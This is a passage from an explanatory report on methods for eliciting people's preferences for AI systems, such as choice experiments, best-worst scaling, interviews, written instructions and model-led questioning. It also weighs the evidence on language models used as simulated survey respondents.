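If a survey asks the lawyer to rank factuality and helpfulness and doesn't allow ties, she has to put one above the other. But her ranking doesn't show how much more she values her first choice than her second. Kirk and colleagues used ratings for *PRISM* partly because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 of the *PRISM* participants back and asked them for both rankings and ratings of four models.

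Ranking four models is manageable, but ranking twelve traits is tedious, and people tend to order the middle of a long list carelessly. Comparing the traits two at a time is easier but takes too long, because twelve traits make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2).

*Best-worst scaling* avoids most of that work. The respondent sees a few traits at a time and picks the most and the least important. Suppose the lawyer sees "accurate", "courteous", "fast" and "explains itself", and picks "accurate" as the most important and "courteous" as the least. Those two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, because "accurate" ranks above the other three, and "fast" and "explains itself" rank above "courteous". Only the order of "fast" and "explains itself" is unknown.

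*A Choice Experiment Model for Honey Attributes* used a survey design that would also fit twelve AI traits. It arranged twelve attributes of honey in nine sets of four, so that each appeared three times. Twelve attributes form 66 possible pairs, but nine sets of four contain only 54, so some attributes never appear together in a single questionnaire. The researchers used four versions of the questionnaire to cover more combinations.

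*What Do Dads Want in a Parenting Program?* uses the simplest score: the number of times an item was picked as best, minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. If the lawyer sees "explains itself" three times and picks it as best twice and never as worst, its score is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Scores run from −1 to 1. With three appearances, one person's score can take only seven values, which is coarse for setting up her own assistant but adequate for an average over a few hundred lawyers.

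According to *Stakeholder preferences for attributes of digital health technologies*, best-worst scaling separates items better than rating scales do. It also avoids agreement bias, since there is no statement to agree with. But it doesn't show whether people want a trait at all. A lawyer who dislikes all four traits in a set still has to pick one as the best. The traits are also listed without amounts. Nearly every lawyer will pick "accurate" over "fast", but if one assistant gets 98% of clauses right in ten minutes and another gets 97% right in ten seconds, many might prefer the second.

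### Choosing between whole systems

A *choice experiment*, also called conjoint analysis, specifies how much of each trait a system has. Each card describes two or more complete systems, and the respondent picks one of them. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists uses of the method in marketing, health economics and political science, and more recently in studies of care robots, workplace monitoring and interfaces for generative AI.

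The researcher first chooses the attributes (the ways the systems can differ) and gives each one a few levels. *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* used six attributes, which the researchers chose after reading earlier work, interviewing pharmacists and asking 15 people without medical training what they needed. Software then combines the levels into descriptions of systems, often at random.

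Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used cards like this one:

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process | AI decides alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | about 10% | about 30% |
| Explanation | none | meaningful explanation |
| Human option from the start | available | available |
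| Human review after rejection | available | available |
| Independent bias audit | not available | not available |

An applicant can't have both the lower error rate and the human decision. Whichever system she picks, she gives something up.

The levels in this experiment make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 systems, and each person saw only sixteen, two on each of eight cards. The researcher can still estimate the effect of every level because the other features vary at random and so balance out. Across thousands of cards, systems with an explanation and systems without one have about the same error rates, so any difference in how often people pick them comes from the explanation.

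Many analyses use a *logit model*. It gives each system a utility, V, which is the sum of the values of its features, and turns utilities into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)],

where exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. Software searches for the feature values that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose lawyers' choices yield a value of 1.2 for citing the precedent behind each clause and 0.7 for delivering a draft in ten seconds instead of ten minutes. System A cites precedents but is slow, so its utility is 1.2. System B is fast but cites nothing, so its utility is 0.7. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.7) about 2.01, the model predicts that lawyers choose A with probability 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 2.01), or 62%, and B with probability 38%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the utilities, 0.5, so adding the same feature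 to both systems would leave them unchanged.

If price is one of the attributes, researchers can also use the model to estimate what a feature is worth in money. With a price coefficient of −0.05 per dollar a month, the fast draft would be worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or $14 a month.

The 62% could mean that every lawyer is torn and leans slightly towards A, or that 62% of them always want A and the rest always want B. A single default would be acceptable in the first case, but the second needs a setting. The basic model can't distinguish the two cases, and a few cards per person don't help much. In the hiring experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how much more often each respondent chose systems with a human involved. The spread between respondents was 0.30, compared with 0.27 in a simulation where everyone had the same preference. The researchers also point out that an average effect can have the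 opposite sign from the majority's preference, because a minority with strong views can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

### What people gave up in two recent experiments

Wang and colleagues gave eight cards each to 1,919 US job seekers and asked which system they would prefer to be evaluated by. They report how much each feature changed the probability that people chose a system, averaged over everything else on the card:

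| Change to the system | Change in probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human review after rejection | +15.6 |
| Human option from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

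In a plain survey, job seekers would probably have called all of these important. In this study, the bias audit affected their choices less than half as much as a right to human review did. An explanation had about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections by nine percentage points, if the effect of errors is roughly linear, as it was in these data. Wang and colleagues caution that such comparisons put the effects on one scale but don't show how much accuracy any applicant would give up for an explanation.

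Because the researchers varied accuracy and the other features separately, they could also test whether a feature matters more when the system is less accurate. The effect of a right to review was almost exactly the same at error rates of 10% and 30%, although it should matter more when there are more mistakes to correct. The value of an explanation hardly changed either. The researchers cite a somewhat different result from Nussberger and colleagues (2022), who asked people to rate how much interpretability mattered across many uses of AI. People valued it at every level of accuracy, but less as accuracy rose. The results may differ because of the question format, or because Nussberger's respondents were judging systems from the outside while the job seekers were imagining their own applications.

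The job seekers also rated each system's acceptability on a five-point scale, and those ratings put the features in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.89). So rating scales are at most part of the problem. People can give useful ratings when what they rate has drawbacks as well as advantages, but a single desirable trait has no drawbacks to weigh.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, asked 1,999 US users to make six choices, each between two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its models on them and whether answers contain sponsored content. Respondents valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and avoiding training at $2.97. The value of avoiding human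 review rose from $9.45 for tasks they considered not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same. A single figure for "privacy" would not have shown these differences between features and between tasks.

These dollar amounts assume that the two plans are alike in every way the cards don't mention. Nobody in the experiment could give up privacy for a more accurate assistant, so the results don't show how people weigh the two. In any choice experiment, which attributes appear important depends partly on which ones the designers included. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of choice experiments, counted 163 attributes, of which 60 concerned usability and 45 performance.

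### When the choices mislead

Cards with too many attributes are hard to read. *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* gives six or seven as the recommended maximum, because a heavier burden lowers the quality of the answers. A tired respondent may look for one familiar item, such as price, and ignore the rest. The ignored traits then get low values in the model, just as they would if the respondent really didn't care about them. The twelve trait pairs from the survey of workers and developers would be too many for one card. A team could use best-worst scaling to find the five or six that matter most to lawyers and build the cards from those.

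Combining traits at random can produce systems that nobody finds believable. A card might offer an assistant that checks every clause against case law, replies in two seconds and costs nothing. A lawyer who doubts the description will answer about the system she thinks she would get instead. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that applicants may take the offer of human review as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than the card claims, which could explain why they did not value review more when the error rate was higher. Removing implausible combinations, however, can make the effects of traits hard to separate. If every thorough assistant on the cards is slow, the researcher can't tell whether lawyers who avoid it dislike thoroughness or waiting.

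Random cards also don't always contain a trade. If everyone preferred whichever level of each feature was more popular on average, one system would be at least as good as the other on all six features in about 27% of the pairs the hiring experiment could produce. Such cards help catch people who aren't reading, but they don't show what an attentive person would sacrifice.

The most serious weakness is that the choices are usually imaginary. Economists call this *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people choose or offer to pay in a survey and what they do when the choice has consequences. People usually overstate what they would pay, because they won't be charged. In the hiring experiment, review and appeal had no drawbacks for the applicant, although Wang and colleagues note that real ones involve delay, effort and an uncertain result. Zou did put a price on each plan, but nobody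 had to pay it. In the same survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. That gap is a reason not to raise a subscription price by $11.20, though it doesn't measure the bias, because people can be concerned without being willing to pay, and roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

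Hypothetical bias may leave people's order of priorities intact even when it distorts the amounts, provided that they exaggerate everything equally. But explanations and privacy sound more respectable than speed, so respondents might overstate how much they value the first two and understate how much they dislike waiting.

A "neither" option makes the choice more realistic, because a lawyer can also keep drafting by hand. The hiring experiment had no such option, so its results show which system applicants prefer but not whether they would accept it. Zou offered one but left those answers out of the estimates, so the dollar values come only from answers in which people chose a plan. If price was the main reason people answered "neither", the values are probably too high for users in general.

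A firm can attach real consequences to these choices inexpensively. It could tell its lawyers that it will pick one of their cards at random and give each lawyer the assistant she chose on that card for the following week. A lawyer who chose slow, fully cited drafts could then have to wait for them. If the firm gives half of the lawyers the same cards with no such promise, the difference between the two groups' choices measures the hypothetical bias for that tool. This works only for systems the firm can supply, which also keeps implausible ones off the cards.

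## Eliciting preferences through interviews, written instructions and examples

A choice card can offer the lawyer "a meaningful explanation", but she has to imagine what that explanation looks like. Other methods start from something more specific: her account of how she works, an instruction she writes, a conversation she makes up, or her reaction to a particular draft. Most of them take more time per person than a rating, and someone usually has to interpret the results before a designer can use them.

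### Interviews and the Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) used a short audio interview before an ordinary survey. Workers answered five open questions aloud and could correct the transcripts as they went. They described their job, their usual tasks, their software and the three tasks that took most of their time, then said how they imagined using AI. The researchers wanted people to have their real work in mind when they gave ratings in the survey.

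Each worker then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task they considered whether automation would threaten their job and how much they enjoyed the work, and then rated how much they wanted an AI system to take it over completely. After four more questions about the task, for example how much expertise it required, they chose a level on the *Human Agency Scale*:

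- **H1:** the AI system handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** it needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** human and system are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the system needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** it can't function without continuous human involvement.

The final data, from January to May 2025, cover 1,500 US workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. The team also asked 52 AI researchers and engineers what level current technology made feasible. At least two of them judged each task.

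Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly chose H5. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for the remaining quarter or so they wanted less. Lawyers mostly chose H3 where experts chose H2, and financial examiners chose H4 where experts chose H1, but aerospace engineers chose H3 where experts chose H5.

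Shao and colleagues call the workers' levels "desired", but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A lawyer could answer H4 because she expects the system to miss a clause, and still wish it could draft the whole lease alone. So the 47.5% may partly show that workers have a lower opinion of AI than the experts do. The interviews somewhat support this reading. When workers described how they might use AI, 28.0% expressed fear or other negative feelings. The most common reason was distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability, which 45.0% of that group mentioned.

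The averages for single tasks are also unreliable. In the researchers' statistical model of how much workers wanted automation, differences between tasks account for 5% of the variance that remains after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The researchers collected 7,016 task ratings before dropping some occupations, so the 844 tasks have at most about eight ratings each on average. Averaging eight ratings gives a reliability of only about 0.3. Differences between tasks account for 40% of the remaining variance in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers picked those tasks because raters agreed closely and the averages were far from the overall mean, which almost guarantees a higher percentage.

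People's spoken answers can be more useful than the ratings they give. One art director wanted AI to make her workflow less tedious but insisted on "No content creation", which gives a designer a specific limit to follow. Shao and colleagues used a language model to extract and group relevant passages from 1,500 transcripts, then checked the groups by hand, so they probably missed any remark that the model passed over. They also warn that workers may hold back if they fear for their jobs or suspect surveillance. A firm that interviews its own staff should expect more of this than a university does.

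### Instructions in the user's own words

Asking people to write a few sentences on how the system should behave, as the *PRISM* participants did, is much less work than interviewing them. It takes minutes, and the result can go directly into an assistant's settings without anyone coding it.

People write instructions for the cases they have in mind. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, because she didn't think to rule that out.

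People also write rules they don't follow. In one experiment in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* by Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), participants described which email addresses a website should accept. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted an address ending in .edu. A language model given these descriptions predicted participants' later judgments slightly worse than the same model given no information about the participants, although the difference could be noise.

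### Scripting the perfect assistant

Some preferences about timing, such as when an assistant should speak up and when it should let a matter drop, are awkward to write as rules but can be shown in a script. In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) had 205 native speakers of British English write both sides of conversations with an imagined assistant that had no technical limits. The conversations covered eight everyday situations, such as playing loud music next to sensitive neighbours, and a ninth that participants invented. Each participant received £3.75, and the median time was 32 minutes.

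In the 1,835 dialogues, participants gave the assistant behaviour that no question had mentioned. For 83.4% of participants, the assistant anticipated a next step at least once, for instance by offering to book tickets after giving the film times. It made jokes for 45.4%, offered opinions for 39.0% and contradicted the user for 8.3%. These figures include people who wrote such a line only once in nine dialogues, so they overstate how often people would want it. Reading the scripts was also slow. Two researchers coded a sample independently, four agreed on the categories, and one then went through the whole set.

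A person who writes both sides of a dialogue never has to deal with an assistant that gets things wrong. In every argument in these dialogues, the user gives in and takes the assistant's advice, but real users are unlikely to give in so readily. A lawyer would probably script the assistant spotting a clause that really was missing, so the designer wouldn't learn how she wants it to word a warning that might be wrong. Writers can also overlook what their script implies. In a third of the dialogues, either the assistant speaks first or the user begins without calling it by name, which would require it to listen all the time. The researchers suggest that participants may not have thought about this. The researchers treat the dialogues as material for a first prototype and expect people's wishes to change once they have used one.

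### Letting a model ask the questions

If people don't foresee the awkward cases, an interviewer can put those cases to them. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 do this by making up examples for the person to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. With each method, it took the person's earlier answers into account. The topics were email addresses, online articles the person might want to read, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Questioning lasted five minutes. They divided the 388 participants among these methods and several comparison methods, including written instructions, with 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and topic.

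Afterwards, participants judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated from the transcript how likely each person was to say yes. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured how far and how quickly this score rose above the model's score before any questions. Yes-or-no questions did better than written instructions on all three subjects, though the groups were too small to be sure of the result for the stolen bread. The advantage was less consistent across all three kinds of question. Questioning did better in six of the ten comparisons that the researchers count, or seven when speed also counted. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less.

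If people construct preferences while answering, the questions might also change what they want. Li and colleagues compared the later judgments of people the model had questioned with those of people who had written instructions, and found no systematic shift. The groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest shift.

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the same task mathematically. Each person has an unknown function that assigns a value to every option, and the questioner tries to infer it from a series of answers. The formulation treats how a person answers separately from this function, so an answer is evidence of what the person values but can be misleading.

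Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten main questions and three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Participants then chose what they would do in 25 moral and social dilemmas. After reading the full interview, a model predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about them. Guessing the other participants' most popular answer was correct 40.7% of the time. Follow-ups tailored to the person did no better than four fixed questions. For 85% of the wrong predictions the researchers examined, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help the model guess people's personality types.

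The two results are compatible if the subject of the questions matters. Li and colleagues' model asked about email addresses and predicted judgments of them, whereas Su and colleagues' model asked about broad areas of the person's psychology and had to predict specific decisions. If so, an assistant learning how a lawyer likes her leases should ask about leases rather than her attitude to risk.

People's patience also limits the method. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants described a picture for a system to reproduce, then answered up to 15 of its questions, stopping whenever they liked. The researchers paid a bonus for good results so that people wouldn't skip to the end. A lawyer with a deadline has no such bonus, and she can't easily tell when the model has asked enough. Participants in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image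 Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) felt that an AI interviewer understood their taste in images, but that feeling isn't evidence that it could predict their taste accurately.

### Stating or showing

All of these methods rely on what people can put into words. A system can instead learn from people's choices, and Ellis and Huang tested which approach works better. Their participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. They had at least a minute to write and could see their earlier choices. Next, they decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

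For each participant, the researchers set up two agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent only the 13 earlier choices and the other only the written instructions. An agent's *match rate* is the share of the person's 13 later choices that it predicted correctly.

Each participant received $5 plus the outcome of one lottery, which an agent or the participant had chosen, so they had a reason to take the study seriously. They earned $12 on average for 27 minutes. Of the 296 US adults who finished, the researchers excluded six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted in text, possibly from a chatbot, which left 267.

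| What the agent knew about the person | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and written instructions is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a lottery in 13. Compared with an agent given neither, choices raised the match rate by nine percentage points and instructions by six. Two choices from difficult pairs predicted as well as a whole set of instructions, but two from easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better, raised the match rate only to 68%.

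The third row of the table suggests that participants' instructions fell short because of how they wrote them, since written instructions could convey nearly all the information in their choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. The instructions still need a good writer, though. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results held, but instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own.

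Choices had the largest advantage for people whose preferences were hard to summarise. For example, many people who prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one switch to the larger prize when both chances are cut to a quarter, to 25% and 20%. Standard economic theory doesn't allow this reversal, because the ratio between the two chances stays the same. Participants who showed no reversals did about equally well with either agent, while each reversal, out of a possible four, widened the advantage of choices by about 1.5 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make these reversals have more to explain. So does a lawyer who wants standard clauses except in certain kinds of case.

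The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants and the agent with the instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Leaving out the ties, 56% of participants had picked the agent that served them better, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They mostly picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the wrong picks came from mistaken expectations.

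But the two agents disagreed on only about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three per person, so which one was "better" for someone often depended on one or two lotteries. Even a participant with excellent self-knowledge would sometimes have picked the worse one. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't know themselves, though it is still a good reason not to have them choose an agent in a settings menu.

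The experiment also suited learning from choices. The researchers designed the later lotteries to be similar in structure to the earlier ones. A lawyer's next task may look nothing like her last, in which case a general instruction might carry over better. Lotteries also differ only in amounts and odds, whereas two drafts of a lease can differ in length, tone and layout at once, so a system may learn the wrong reason for her choice.

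Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar pattern in office work. Fifty people each made 15 choices between two emails, picking the one they would rather have AI help draft. Afterwards they ranked urgency as most important, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency didn't. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. The paper calls this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong, because urgency and effort had almost the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18).

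A team can use more than one source of preferences. For example, a model can draft an instruction from a person's choices and let her correct it. The team also needs to decide what the system should do when the instruction and the choices conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

### One preference on a factory line

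Suppose a technician on a bottling line gets fault reports from an AI system. She wants them concise, with the station, the fault and the first thing to check. But when a fault keeps coming back, she wants its full history. She would tick "concise" on a trait scale, which would not record the exception. The table shows what she might provide under each method.

| Method | What she provides | What the designer learns | What is still missing |
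|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | She reads reports on a handheld, in gloves, while the line is stopped | Why length matters, and that a report must fit on one small screen | Which details to cut |
| Human Agency Scale | H2 for logging a fault, H4 for restarting the line | How to divide the work | Anything about the report itself |
| Written instruction | "Keep it short. Station and fault." | A rule that the system can use today | The exception for repeated faults |
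| Imagined dialogue | The system reports a jam in one line, she asks whether it has happened before, and it lists the last three | That history can wait until she asks | How to report an uncertain diagnosis, since the system in her script is always right |
| Model-led questions | Asked about a sensor that has tripped three times in a shift, she wants the history at once | The exception | Any exception the model doesn't ask about |
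| Choices between reports | She picks the shorter report in eight pairs and the longer one in the two with repeated faults | Roughly how short, and when not | Whether she chose for length or because the short reports put the station first |

Her dialogue and her answer to the model differ on whether the history should appear only when she asks for it. She may not have pictured a third failure when she wrote the dialogue. A rating survey wouldn't help here. In the data from Shao and colleagues, quality control managers were among the keenest on automating defect tracking (4.50 out of 5, from at most ten people), but we can't learn from that rating what a technician needs to read beside a stopped machine.

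The team could settle the point by showing her a few more pairs of reports about repeated faults. The reports in each pair would be identical except that one includes the history and the other offers it on request. The team could then have a model draft an instruction from her choices and show it to her. If the draft says "never more than twenty words" and she adds "unless it's the third time this shift", the team has the exception in her own words.

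## Using language models in place of respondents

Ranjit and colleagues collected human ratings for 171 tasks but wanted to describe 10,131. Asking three workers about each task would have required more than 30,000 sets of answers, and asking the twenty needed for a dependable default would have required more than 200,000. Prolific also had no matching work function for 303 of the 512 occupations, so a larger budget alone would not have been enough. They therefore used *simulated respondents*, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as a given kind of person would.

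### How GPT-4o answered as a worker or a developer

For a lawyer's task, the worker prompt described GPT-4o as a professional working as a lawyer. It included the one-line O\*NET description and instructions to rate the same 45 statements from 0 to 4. GPT-4o had to write a reason of up to 50 words before each rating, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The developer prompt described GPT-4o as designing AI systems for a lawyer and left out the 33 statements about how the work feels.

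Neither prompt mentioned age, experience or type of practice, so the model had to answer for a generic lawyer, which hides how much real lawyers differ. The two prompts differed only in the role and the preceding questions. Any gap between simulated workers and simulated developers therefore comes from those questions or from what GPT-4o has learned about the two roles.

### What the agreement figures show

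To test the method, Ranjit and colleagues added GPT-4o to the human raters and checked whether the intraclass correlation rose. As a control, they shuffled the model's ratings, which kept the mix of high and low scores but broke the link between each rating and its task.

| Survey | People only | With GPT-4o | Gain | Gain from shuffled ratings | Shuffled gain as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
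| Workers | 0.634 | 0.742 | 0.108 | 0.079 | 73% |
| Developers | 0.629 | 0.673 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 36% |

The researchers conclude that the gains reflect real agreement, because the real ratings did better than the shuffled ones by a statistically reliable margin. But that margin is only about 0.03 in both surveys. Most of the workers' gain, and about a third of the developers', required no knowledge of the task.

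Adding a rater can raise the coefficient for reasons unrelated to the task. Some versions of the intraclass correlation measure the reliability of the raters' average, and that reliability usually improves as raters are added. If the workers' 0.634 measures the reliability of an average of three raters, adding a fourth, equally reliable rater would raise it to about 0.70.

Purely random ratings would normally lower the coefficient, though, so the shuffled ratings must have kept some useful information, probably about how people tend to answer each question. Most people deny that their work is pointless and agree that it matters to their organisation, so ratings that reflect this will match many human answers even if those for leases and nursing are swapped. That would also explain why shuffled ratings helped more in the workers' survey, which had 33 statements of this sort.

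The distances between ratings are easier to interpret. GPT-4o's ratings differed from an individual worker's by 1.10 points on average, while two workers' ratings differed from each other by 1.02. For developers, the figures were 1.31 and 1.30. By this measure, the model is about as useful as one extra respondent. The average of three people's ratings is better than a single rating because their individual errors partly cancel, but three runs of the same model would tend to repeat the same errors.

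Some of the model's errors were large. On the AI traits, GPT-4o gave the task of recruiting sponsors, participants or volunteers for fundraising events 3.08 out of 4, while people gave it 0.94. The paper illustrates this result with the warmth item, but the numbers fit averages over all twelve trait items, so they don't show the gap on warmth itself. Ranjit and colleagues explain that the model emphasised emotional engagement, tailoring and insight, while people saw the task as mainly functional. A designer who relied on the model would have built these fundraisers a much more elaborate assistant than they asked for.

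For the AI traits, only 1.75% of differences were two points or more. That is three of the 171 tasks, which suggests that the researchers compared twelve-item averages here too. Averages can hide errors in opposite directions: if the model rated warmth two points too high and strictness two points too low, the average would not change. The model's ratings were also more uniform and more optimistic than people's. For example, the model gave drafting legal documents a score of 0.00 for pointlessness, while people averaged 1.93.

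Ranjit and colleagues repeated their main analyses with human ratings alone and again found that workers favoured straightforwardness and developers favoured politeness, so that result doesn't depend on the model. Some smaller differences between the two groups changed, including the one over whether a system should be precise or simple. The human ratings cover 12 sectors and the model's cover 19, so at least seven sectors have no human ratings to check the model's against. The large number of simulated ratings can also make the results look more certain than they are. Rating more tasks shrinks the margin of error around a sector's average, but it doesn't correct an error in how GPT-4o simulates developers' preferences, which would affect every task.

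### Simulated twins of real people

A job title gives a model little information about a person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a detailed profile would help. The 530 people who returned from the original *PRISM* study each had four rounds of conversation, three on the original study's themes and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they talked to four AI models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them.

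One was a standard Llama model from Meta, and another was a Llama model prompted with information about the participant. The other two had extra training on *PRISM* ratings, one of them with an adjustment for each individual.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a simulated twin of each participant. They gave GPT-4o the participant's demographics and the participant's own descriptions of their values and of how an AI system should behave. One version of the twin read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. The other held its own conversations first, as it would have to if it replaced people altogether.

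The researchers used each participant's consistency with herself as a benchmark. Each participant had also rated the four models from 0 to 100 in the same round, so the researchers turned her ratings into a ranking and compared it with the one she gave directly. The table includes Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

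| Source of the ranking | Picked the participant's favourite | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Twin that read the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Even when given the real conversations, the twin chose the wrong favourite three times in five. People were not perfectly consistent either, although they gave both answers in the same sitting.

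The twins did much better on the overall result. Estimates of how strongly twins and people favoured each model correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, but each correlation was based on only four models. The twins that read the conversations reached 0.99 even though they reversed the top two models, which people had ranked close together. A team is most likely to need a survey when two designs are that close.

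GPT-4o was also sensitive to the order in which it saw the models. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last in 7.2%, although the order was random. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring any one model overall, but it still affects each judgement.

The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o wrote long, polished messages, agreed readily with whatever it was told and kept to familiar policy debates such as universal basic income. People wrote in fragments and raised subjects such as abortion and immigration. The models being tested were more opinionated and more flattering with the simulated users. If a team tested its drafting assistant on simulated lawyers, it would learn how the assistant behaves with agreeable lawyers who write long messages,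 which may differ from how it behaves with real ones.

Kirk and colleagues point out that they tested a common but fairly basic method, and that simulators trained specifically to imitate people may do better.

### Comparing models with a simple lookup

The accuracy of simulated respondents is hard to judge without knowing how well a much simpler method would do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes that comparison using ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Four models predicted a person's answer to a question from that person's demographics: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two sizes of Llama.

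The main alternative was a lookup table built from half of the real respondents and tested on the others. It predicted each person's answer using the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model matched it. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the language models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse. Giving credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion.

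The models were much better at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed, particularly when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. On the American questions, asking for probabilities reduced the error from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones. A team that wants an average or a range should therefore ask the model for the probability of each answer.

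But the models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but about 67% of the variation in one model's answers. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the typical gap between groups was more than twice the real one. A team using those answers to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, the simulation showed a large division where people barely differed.

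None of these questions concerned AI traits or work tasks. Still, the job titles in the prompts that Ranjit and colleagues used serve much the same purpose as political views do here. If GPT-4o exaggerates differences between roles in the same way, the simulated gaps between workers and developers will be too wide. The gap on politeness in production jobs is 2.8 points out of a possible 4. Human ratings support the direction of the politeness gap, but its size could still be wrong.

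Sonnet 4.6, the more capable model, exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should make no difference, changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American questions and 14% to 23% on the international ones. Newer models might do better, but a team would have to test that.

### Where simulated answers can help

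Simulated answers are safest when people will give the final answers. A team preparing a survey can ask a model to interpret each task, then compare its interpretation with a lawyer's to find ambiguous descriptions, like the one for recording survey data, before paying for ratings. A model can also help choose which tasks to survey first, provided that the team includes some at random in case the model missed important ones.

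Simulated answers are also reasonable for estimating rough averages across a large group, if human answers from the same group support the estimates. The evidence is much weaker for using them to set one lawyer's preferences, choose between two similar designs or decide which groups need different defaults. They are also no basis for telling an employer what its staff want, because nobody on the staff has said anything and the model may exaggerate their differences.

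### Checks to run first

Suppose the team building the drafting assistant has a list of 60 legal tasks but only enough money to survey lawyers about 15. It should choose the 15 at random, because a model that does well on common tasks may fail on rare ones. About twenty lawyers should rate each task, and whoever writes the model's prompt should not see the lawyers' ratings.

The simplest baseline for the model is a constant. If lawyers' ratings for "imaginative" average 1.9 across the other surveyed tasks, the team can predict 1.9 for every new task. If the model's predictions are further from the human averages than this constant is, the model adds nothing about how legal tasks differ, however high its intraclass correlation is. The team should run this comparison separately for each trait so that errors on warmth and strictness can't cancel out.

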